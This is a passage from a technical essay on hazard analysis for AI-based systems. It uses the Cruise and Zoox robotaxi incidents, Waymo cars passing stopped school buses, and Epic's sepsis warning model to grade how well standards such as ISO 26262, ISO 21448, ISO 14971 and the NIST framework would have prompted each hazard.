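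With S3, E1 and C3 the total is 7, so the hazard gets ASIL A, the lowest level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives the failure of both rear lights as an example of ASIL A. But an analyst who thought people usually survive being dragged at 7.7 mph would choose S2, which would lower the total to 6 and give no ASIL. Choosing E0 instead of E1 would also give no ASIL.

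Rarity matters because engineers can't give every conceivable accident top priority. Even a hazard rated ASIL A needs a safety goal, so someone would have to write down that the car must not move with a person underneath. But there are good reasons to doubt the E1 exposure rating.

One is the size of the fleet. Exposure classes describe how often a single vehicle meets a situation, but the same software version runs in every robotaxi a company owns. Cruise estimated that its defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For the motorist above, that is once in 800 to 8,000 years. If 950 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, such a collision would happen between once every two years and almost five times a year.

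The rating also depends on how the analyst words the situation. "Person under the car after a crash" is E1, but "car standing in a city street with people close by" is E4 because it happens on almost every trip. With S3 and C3, the first wording gives ASIL A and the second gives ASIL D, even though the software error could be the same.

Exposure also depends on how the car drives. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that researchers sometimes estimate exposure from records of human traffic, which may not fit automated vehicles. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) says exposure can't be independent of the driving system. In the Cruise case, for example, software that speeds up towards a person in a crosswalk will hit more people than a driver who slows down, so the analyst can't look up the exposure before knowing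 how the software behaves.

One alternative replaces the letters with a target rate. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses a "quantitative risk norm", which sets a minimum average time between accidents of each severity. Dividing the average time between dangerous encounters by that minimum gives the highest acceptable chance of an accident per encounter. Suppose a person ends up on the ground against a robotaxi once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the norm allows one dragging in 10 million hours. The software may then drive off wrongly in at most one such case in 100. The limit is still looser for rarer encounters, but engineers can test whether the software meets it, and they have to put a dummy on the ground next to the car to do so.

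### Components with no ASIL

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework*, by four engineers at Qualcomm, covers the hazards at the bottom of the scale. Its example is a driver-assistance feature for hands-free driving on motorways. The software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

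In the HARA, the engineers rate this event S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so the component that checks the location gets no ASIL. The stated reason is that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. The engineers then assess the same event under the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, using only severity and controllability at this stage. Since both are above zero, the risk needs further assessment, however rare the situation is. They consider frequency later, when they compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion.

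In the example, the engineers assume that the remaining risk is too high. They show that a component without an ASIL can contribute to a serious accident, but not how often this happens. Still, the argument fits the Cruise crash closely. Moving with a person underneath would pass the SOTIF screen at S2 or S3 and at any exposure, so a low frequency could not end the analysis early. The mislabelled lane edge is also much like the Qualcomm example, because a map label marking where a car may park looks harmless but can be dangerous when someone is under the car.

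### Whether a competent HARA would have covered it

A car engineer might well object that any competent HARA would have covered something as obvious as movement after a crash. Cruise's design supports this. Its software distinguished front, rear, left and right impacts and ranked collisions by likely injury. It treated unidentified small objects as people and reserved the emergency stop for the more serious cases. Cruise's engineers evidently knew before October 2023 that a car shouldn't always move after hitting someone. Neither published report includes a HARA, and Exponent did not review Cruise's overall safety systems, so it is impossible to tell how the engineers had rated the hazard.

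The objection is right about the hazard but wrong about how it arose. Under ISO 26262, analysts assume the specification is safe and look for departures from it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* illustrates this with potholes. If no requirement mentions bad road surfaces, the analysis won't produce any safety measure for them. Cruise had specified that the car should pull over after a side impact, even one with a pedestrian. A HARA could list "moves after a frontal impact" as a malfunction, but Cruise intended the car to move after a side impact.

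The misread impact is also hard to handle under the standard, which expects engineers to fix every error they identify. The same paper notes that no current perception system can meet with certainty a requirement such as never mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact, so the design has to remain safe when the software makes that mistake.

Cruise had designed the pull-over as a safety measure. ISO 26262 requires a safe state after a dangerous fault, and for automated cars that usually means a "minimal risk condition", such as standing at the side of the road. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. An analyst who has listed pulling over as the answer to other hazards is less likely to examine it as a hazard itself. STPA handles this better because the analyst has to ask when the command "pull over" would be dangerous.

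Engineers' judgements about what is realistic could also have undermined a good analysis. After the crash, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into another lane. Koopman is right, but even without foreseeing this, the engineers needed only to ask whether someone might be under the car, however that person got there, and make the car wait for a remote operator to check. A waiting car can block traffic, and the city had complained for months about robotaxis obstructing streets and emergency crews. But the remote staff connected within seconds, so the delay would usually have been short.

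### Grades for the hazard

The grades below are for "after hitting a person, the vehicle moves while the person is underneath".

| Text | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Contained | Risks to health and safety include it, but nothing leads to movement after a crash |
| prEN 18228, free text | Contained | The leads are to advertised uses and misuse, and this was neither |
| NIST framework | Contained before the crash, prompted since | MAP 5.1 leads to public incident reports |
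| ISO/IEC 23894, headings | Contained | "Level of automation" raises the question of who decides to move, but not where the victim is |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Contained | The report covers backup safety functions, once someone has found the hazard |
| ISO 26262, HARA | Prompted | The analyst has to combine unwanted movement with situations where people are close |

An outsider working through the HARA would have to consider a stationary car that moves when it shouldn't, then ask who might be near it. They would think first of someone in front of the car, and soon after of someone under it. The grade is based on free text and applies only to the hazard. The grade for the misread side impact is "absent" because ISO 26262 leaves errors of that kind to the SOTIF standard.

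NIST's MAP 2.2, on a system's knowledge limits, comes close to "prompted". It should lead an engineer to ask where the sensors are blind, and one answer is the space under the car. But the engineer would probably think of fog, darkness and unusual objects first, and could write several pages about them without getting to that space.

Using MAP 5.1 before October 2023 might have done harm. Public reports about robotaxis were then mostly about stranded cars that blocked traffic and fire crews. An analyst who studied those incidents would have concluded that a stopped robotaxi should get out of the way quickly. Koopman suggests that criticism of these blockages may have led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, although the only reason given in the investigation is reaching a minimal risk condition. Records of ordinary road accidents would have been a better guide, because human drivers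 have also dragged people they had run over.

Since November 2023, the same search has readily found Cruise's recall, but a similar hazard later appeared at Zoox. In May 2025, 18 months after that recall became public, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speeds the software could lose track of a person lying next to the car. Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but the company cited it only as protection at higher speeds. An engineer who read Cruise's recall narrowly would have checked for people under the car after a frontal crash, and could still have missed the case of a rider lying beside it.

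## The Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus that is letting children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers, generally in both directions, must stop and wait until the arm folds back, because children may be crossing in front of the bus. From September 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly passed buses that had their lights flashing and stop signs out, often after stopping or slowing down for them. None of the known incidents involved a collision.

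### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down the road past its entire left side. On the way it passed close to students getting off. After video reached the news media, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

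The best records come from Austin, Texas, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations (Austin ISD, 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. In one incident, a car drove past the bus "while the student was still in the road" (letter quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., but Waymo refused.

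On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Early that month, the district had also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's head of transportation said two or three more violations followed.

The incident with the most detailed public record happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on an undivided road with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo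 car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026), and has not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

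On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which also mentions a separate investigation into a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Austin's list had 19 entries by 20 November and only five more by mid-January, so NHTSA presumably also counted incidents from later months or other places. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is consistent with NHTSA's count if the incidents stopped in the spring, or if the police issued no tickets for later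 ones.

### Waymo's explanation

In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to software features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to make room. The fix gave staying stopped precedence over making room. In the Cruise crash, too, the software moved the car when it should have stayed stopped.

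Waymo's explanation fits the cars that stopped and then left, but it probably doesn't cover every incident. Austin's head of transportation said some cars did not stop at all. Education Week reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the release, although the schools may simply have started counting that month. The software fix also didn't prevent the 12 January incident, in which the car stopped and a person gave the wrong answer.

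Waymo also disputes how dangerous the incidents were. It said the cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's report of a student still in the road doesn't strictly contradict this, since the student may have been clear of the car's path. But a bus hides children from the sensors until they step out. At 30 mph, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes hard needs about 20 metres to stop, and a child stepping out from in front of the bus may be only five metres away.

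Comparisons with human drivers are harder to judge. Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than people at this task, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its safety chief also cited 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, but that figure is for driving in general. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people around school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers, so Waymo's 24 are a very small share, but Waymo's share of the traffic is also small. A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its cars' number.

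### How ISO 21448 would treat the problem

Hazards of this kind fall under the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. It starts from functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) defines as either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the equipment can do. For example, the specification might omit a traffic rule, or a camera might be unable to make out a stop arm at 60 metres. An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition activates it.

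According to Waymo, the insufficiency was a rule about making room that had no exception for a bus with its stop arm extended. The triggering condition was a bus stopped where the new predictions made the car appear to be in the bus's way. Together they produced the hazardous behaviour, which was driving past the bus. Harm would also require that a child be crossing and that nobody be able to prevent the collision.

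An analyst who follows the standard works through this chain in a fixed order. The analyst first describes what the vehicle should do, then identifies hazards, evaluates them and sets a criterion for how much risk may remain. The analyst then searches for insufficiencies and triggering conditions in both the planning software and the sensors. Engineers change the design where the risk is too high and test the result before deciding on release. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles in use.

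The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. This gives four areas, here with examples for a school bus:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The bus is straight ahead with its arm out, and tests show that the car waits | The bus has an unusual pattern of lights, which nobody tested but the car handles correctly |
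| **Hazardous** | Engineers have found that the car can't see the arm from a side street, and are working on it | The car calculates that it is blocking the bus and drives off |

When engineers know that a scenario is hazardous, they change the car or restrict its use, then repeat the scenario until they can show that it is no longer dangerous. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving many miles on varied roads or by varying simulations at random, and handle the ones they find the same way. They will never find them all, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is below the criterion.

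ISO mentions a long run without hazardous behaviour as one kind of evidence. If a car wrongly passes a stopped bus with probability p at each encounter, the chance of n encounters without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate above p with 95% confidence, testers need about 3/p encounters in a row without an error. That means about 300 encounters for a rate of 1%, and 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

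In the four-hour parking-lot test in Austin, two cars would have had 96 encounters with buses if each had one every five minutes. Even with no violations in the test, the true error rate could still have been about 3%, or 30 violations for every 1,000 stopped buses. A parking lot also probably lacks the passing traffic that could make a waiting car calculate that it is blocking traffic. In a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Waymo said its work with the district included collecting data on light patterns and conditions. That was a sensible use of four hours, but the test could not show that a rare error had been eliminated.

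Test results also apply only to the software version tested. Waymo's system had reached 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the trouble. Koopman notes that if the behaviour was new that autumn, the earlier miles were little evidence of safety around buses, because the cars had driven them with different software. Under ISO 21448, engineers should revisit scenarios they had already marked as safe when a release changes how the car predicts what other road users will do.

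Monitoring on the road did find the problem. According to Waymo's filing, the first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then passed it. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and had it on every car by 17 November, eight weeks after that event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

### Restricting when and where the cars drive

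Austin's school district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road during certain hours, in effect a change to their operational design domain (ODD). ISO defines an ODD as the specific conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function, which can include places, times and weather. A company whose cars can't yet handle school buses can take the cars off the road when most school buses are out.

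Under the restriction, Waymo would have lost a little over eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours. The demand was reasonable, at least until a longer record showed that the fix worked, because the district had recorded five violations after Waymo first said the updates were in place. A company that believed its fix worked would still naturally find the restriction excessive. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses, either of which would have disrupted service less.

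A restriction by time of day would still have missed a school bus on a midday field trip. The ODD also determines which laws a car has to follow, because school bus rules differ between states, such as whether oncoming traffic must stop on a divided road. Expanding to a new city can therefore make a specification incomplete even if the software hasn't changed. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by ODD or by location.

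### Training data and prompt lists

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on machine-learning components, extends this analysis to the data. According to its abstract, it covers the quality and completeness of data, safety requirements for the AI system, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. Its table of contents lists several pages on the safety analysis of datasets and a heading on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model after problems in the field.

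A dataset analysis for school buses would check how many training scenes show a stop arm edge-on from a side street, or red lights against a low sun. It would also check whether enough scenes show a bus standing still for a long time when the correct response is to keep waiting. Koopman says that rare situations with their own rules are where he would expect trouble from end-to-end machine learning, in which a single model learns to drive from examples. A stop sign on a bus has a different meaning from one on a post, and most of the stop signs in the data will be on posts. Waymo doesn't say in its filing whether the changed prediction method was learned, so bad data is only a possible cause.

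UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, relies more on memory aids. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard provides long lists of topics for the argument, with examples and common mistakes, and marks how strongly it requires each topic. If a topic doesn't apply, the developer can explain why. Koopman led the drafting.

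Such lists suit an engineer who is new to the field, because someone else has already thought of the unusual cases. But engineers can end up just filling them in like a form, and they can easily overlook an item that the drafters forgot. An entry on the stop arms of school buses would earn the grade "named", and one on vehicles with their own traffic rules would earn "prompted". Whether the lists name school buses is unconfirmed, so UL 4600 gets no grade below.

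### A small STPA of the remote assistant

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits the event of 12 January because the car had already acted correctly. The loss to prevent is an injury to a child. The hazard, in the narrow sense that Leveson and Thomas use, is that the car passes a school bus while the bus's signals are active. A second hazard is that the car stays stopped where it blocks an ambulance, so reducing one hazard can increase the other.

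Three parties give commands. The bus driver tells traffic to stop by switching on the lights and extending the arms. The car's software decides when to move. The remote assistant only answers the software's question, but the answer works as a command if the car drives off in response to a "No". Other drivers give no commands, but the assistant and the software may both take cues from what they do.

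The analyst then goes through the ways in which an answer could be dangerous. Only the second row describes a known event.

| Answer | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | The software stops waiting after a set time and decides alone |
| "No" | The signals are on, as on 12 January |
| "Yes" | The bus has finished loading, and the waiting car blocks an ambulance |
| "No", too early | The bus is still slowing down, and the arm comes out a moment later |
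| "No", too late | The signals were off when the assistant looked, but have come on by the time the car moves |
| Any answer, in the wrong order | The software applies an answer about one bus to the next bus |
| "No", applied too long | The software keeps using the answer after the signals come back on |
| "Yes", applied too briefly | The software drops the answer while the arm is still out |

The next step is to ask why a careful person might answer "No" in front of a bus with its arms out. The NTSB has not said why this assistant did, or what they could see. One possible reason is that the question combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The question also omits that a "No" may send the car past children.

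The picture may also have been misleading. The bus's lights were strobing, so a still image or choppy video could have caught them between flashes. Four cars had also driven past the bus by the time the assistant replied, which may have led the assistant to conclude that the lights were off. This last possibility is the most troubling, because the assistant would be most likely to make a mistake when other drivers are already breaking the law.

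Delay and training could also matter. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, which found that robotaxi companies set very different limits on acceptable delay between car and operator. The inquiry also found that only Waymo used overseas operators, and that a substantial share of its operators had no US driving licence. Someone who has never driven in the United States may not know how strict the school-bus rule is. But the assistant on 12 January was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain that answer.

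An obvious remedy is to require a second assistant to agree, but both might make the same mistake because they would see the same video, with the same four cars going by. Suppose Waymo's cars ask assistants about 10,000 buses with active signals in a year, and an assistant wrongly answers "No" once in 200 times. With one assistant, 50 cars a year would pass loading buses. With a second, the number would fall to one car every four years if their errors were independent, but only to 25 cars a year if the second assistant repeated half of the first one's mistakes.

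Changing what the answer can make the car do would probably help more. Waymo could split the question into three: whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether any red light is flashing, and whether an arm is out. The software could also discard an answer after a few seconds, and keep the car stopped despite a "No" while its own cameras detect flashing red lights. The last rule would leave some cars stuck behind buses whose lights fail to turn off, and a person would have to clear each case, but that seems a minor drawback.

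The table was written with hindsight, but a "No" has only a few possible consequences, and an analyst could have checked each of them before January 2026. NHTSA came close to identifying the problem without seeing the design. In its letter of 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the car or the assistant could decide to proceed. The event in Austin happened 40 days later, about a week before the answers were due.

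### Grades for the two hazards

The first hazard is that the car's software misreads or misapplies a local traffic rule, so the car breaks the rule. The second is that a car correctly stops but then drives on because a person gives it a wrong answer.

| Text | Traffic rule | Wrong answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Prompted, narrowly | Contained | The paragraph on people under 18 leads to schoolchildren, but not to remote staff |
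| prEN 18228, free text | Contained | Contained | Context of use is broad, and an honest mistake isn't misuse |
| NIST framework | Prompted | Prompted | MAP 1.1 covers "context-specific laws", and MAP 2.2 covers human oversight |
| ISO/IEC 23894, headings | Contained | Prompted | "Level of automation" leads to who decides when the car moves |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Contained | Absent | The report deals with failures of learned components, not of people |
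| ISO 26262, HARA | Absent | Absent | Neither hazard needs a malfunction |
| ISO 21448, free text | Prompted | Prompted | The text mentions uncommon road signs and help from remote users |
| ISO/PAS 8800, free text | Contained | Absent | Complete data would include school buses, but the assistant isn't an AI component |
| UL 4600 | Not graded | Not graded | The grade depends on the wording of the lists |

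ISO 21448 covers both the stop sign and remote assistance well. Its examples of specification gaps include a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included the sign, and a stop sign that folds out of a bus fits that example well. The standard's scope also includes assistance by a remote user that can affect the vehicle's decisions. An outsider who read that would soon ask what happens when the remote user is wrong.

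NIST's framework gets the same grades, though it did not for the Cruise crash. The difference is that an engineer who has to document the laws that apply to a car in Austin will find the section on school buses in the Texas Transportation Code, whereas no legal code mentions a pedestrian lying under a robotaxi. MAP 2.2 is a weaker lead because it suggests a person who corrects the machine's mistakes, and on 12 January the assistant introduced one. But a team that documents how the assistant oversees the car has to write down what the assistant sees and what each answer does.

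These grades are of limited use for judging Waymo's work, because its engineers plainly knew the rule. The cars stopped for school buses, but the engineers made a mistake in how that rule interacted with another one. The introduction to ISO 21448 also helps with that problem, because it warns that interactions with other vehicle functions can create hazards. Nothing in NIST's framework narrows the search in the same way. Waymo may still not have found every such interaction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they did not always stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals.

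## The Epic sepsis warning model in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and patients do better when they get antibiotics early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model can hurt a patient only through what doctors and nurses do or don't do after seeing its score.

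*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record. Epic derived the weights from pooled data from three healthcare organisations. The formula gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital system chose 6.

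### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations these patients had between December 2018 and October 2019.

The researchers measured how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without by using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

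The results look like this per 1,000 hospitalisations, with rounding errors of one here and there:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of every 1,000 patients, 66 had sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 181 patients in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 22 patients with sepsis whom it flagged. They had not promptly treated the other five or so, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

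Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that ward staff would do better with a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce the 159 false alarms but add to the 44 missed cases. The choice of 6 can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

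The definition of sepsis also helps explain why Epic's results differed from the Michigan team's. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considers too imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

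### Predictions made before doctors act

A warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues therefore evaluated the model's scores in three ways, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The strictest test excluded every score after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
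|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, the first order came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who began treatment could raise the score and then receive an alert about sepsis they already suspected. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the data encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

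That probably explains only part of the drop, because sepsis is also harder to predict earlier. The researchers built a simple comparison model that used no orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may come from having less information.

Epic answered that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published good results. In one before-and-after study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this study identified patients by billing codes, and that staff who are looking for sepsis find more mild cases, which by itself lowers the death rate. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients did not get antibiotics any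 sooner.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of the two versions, using the same 227,091 patient visits at four health systems for both. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the old version's rate. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order, a test that the first version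 failed, the new version's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90.

One weakness of the study is that staff could see the new alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model could partly create the cases it was counted as predicting. The study found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect unlikely. It also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because the new version isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

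Dutta and colleagues avoided the first problem by hiding the scores from staff during 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Per 1,000 visits, the model caught 24 of 29 sepsis cases and flagged 188 other patients. These figures look much better than Michigan's in 2021, but two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to rule out. The AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions of sepsis, so Epic and its critics could have disagreed even if both calculated correctly.

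The team reports no significant loss of performance before treatment. This is true for scores before the first culture or antibiotic order, but for scores before the first lactate test, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version may therefore still depend somewhat on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question the usual practice of evaluating the model on the highest score from each hospital stay. At the Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts, patients without sepsis typically stayed under five hours and those with it almost a week, so patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. Evaluated this way, the new version of the model had an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers instead tested at each hour whether a high score meant sepsis within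 the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts used the version without local retraining, which probably made the results worse.

### How ISO 14971 works

An analysis under ISO 14971, the medical-device standard that underlies the European draft prEN 18228, begins with the intended use and foreseeable misuse. Epic described its model as a way to help clinicians identify sepsis cases that are hard to spot. An analyst working from that description would ask how often the model warns about patients whose sepsis clinicians have not yet recognised. A foreseeable misuse is to rule out sepsis because a patient's score is low.

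The next steps are to identify the characteristics that affect safety and then the hazards "in both normal and fault conditions". Including normal conditions matters for learned systems. The sepsis model had no fault when it missed two-thirds of cases, so an analysis limited to malfunctions, as in ISO 26262, would have revealed little about those misses.

For each hazard, the analyst writes down a foreseeable sequence of events that leads to a hazardous situation. For example, when an alert is late, a patient's infection worsens while the score stays below the threshold, and a concerned nurse waits because the screen shows no warning. The hazardous situation is an untreated patient with sepsis, and the harm is organ damage or death.

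The analyst then estimates P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that it leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm, which the analyst combines with the severity of that harm.

Suppose staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance in one in 20 of the cases the first version missed, and began treatment three hours later as a result. With 44 missed cases per 1,000 hospitalisations, P1 is 2.2 per 1,000. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% rise in mortality for each hour of delay. If 10% of these patients would have died without the delay, three hours add about 1.2 percentage points to their mortality, which is P2 for death. That gives one extra death per 38,000 hospitalisations, or about one in the whole Michigan study. No hospital would notice so small an increase, and the death would be unlikely to appear in any adverse-event report.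 Across five million hospitalisations a year, there would be about 130 such deaths.

The manufacturer compares each risk with its criteria and reduces any that are too high, choosing controls in much the same order of preference as under Article 9 of the AI Act. It must also check whether these controls create new risks.

If the residual risk is still too high and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. For the sepsis model, risk and benefit could be close. Among the patients whom the first version flagged, about five per 1,000 had not had timely antibiotics. If half of them got treatment three hours sooner because of the alert, the model would save about as many lives as are lost in the example above. Whether it saves more lives than it loses depends on how staff react when there is an alert and when there isn't, which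 the validation studies didn't measure.

Finally, the manufacturer reviews the whole process and collects information during production and after sale. For a model like this one, somebody has to compare scores with patients' outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did three years after the release. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because a case of sepsis that the model missed looks like any other case.

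### Three clinical hazards

The same steps, applied to a late alert and two other hazards, give this:

| Hazard | Sequence of events | Hazardous situation | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late alert | The score crosses the threshold too late, and staff wait for it | A septic patient goes untreated | Test how long before treatment the alerts come |
| Alarm fatigue | Staff dismiss many false alerts, then a true one | A septic patient goes untreated despite an alert | Send alerts to a team that checks them |
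| Encoded suspicion | Nobody suspects sepsis or orders tests, so the score stays low | A septic patient has a reassuring score | Remove orders from the inputs |

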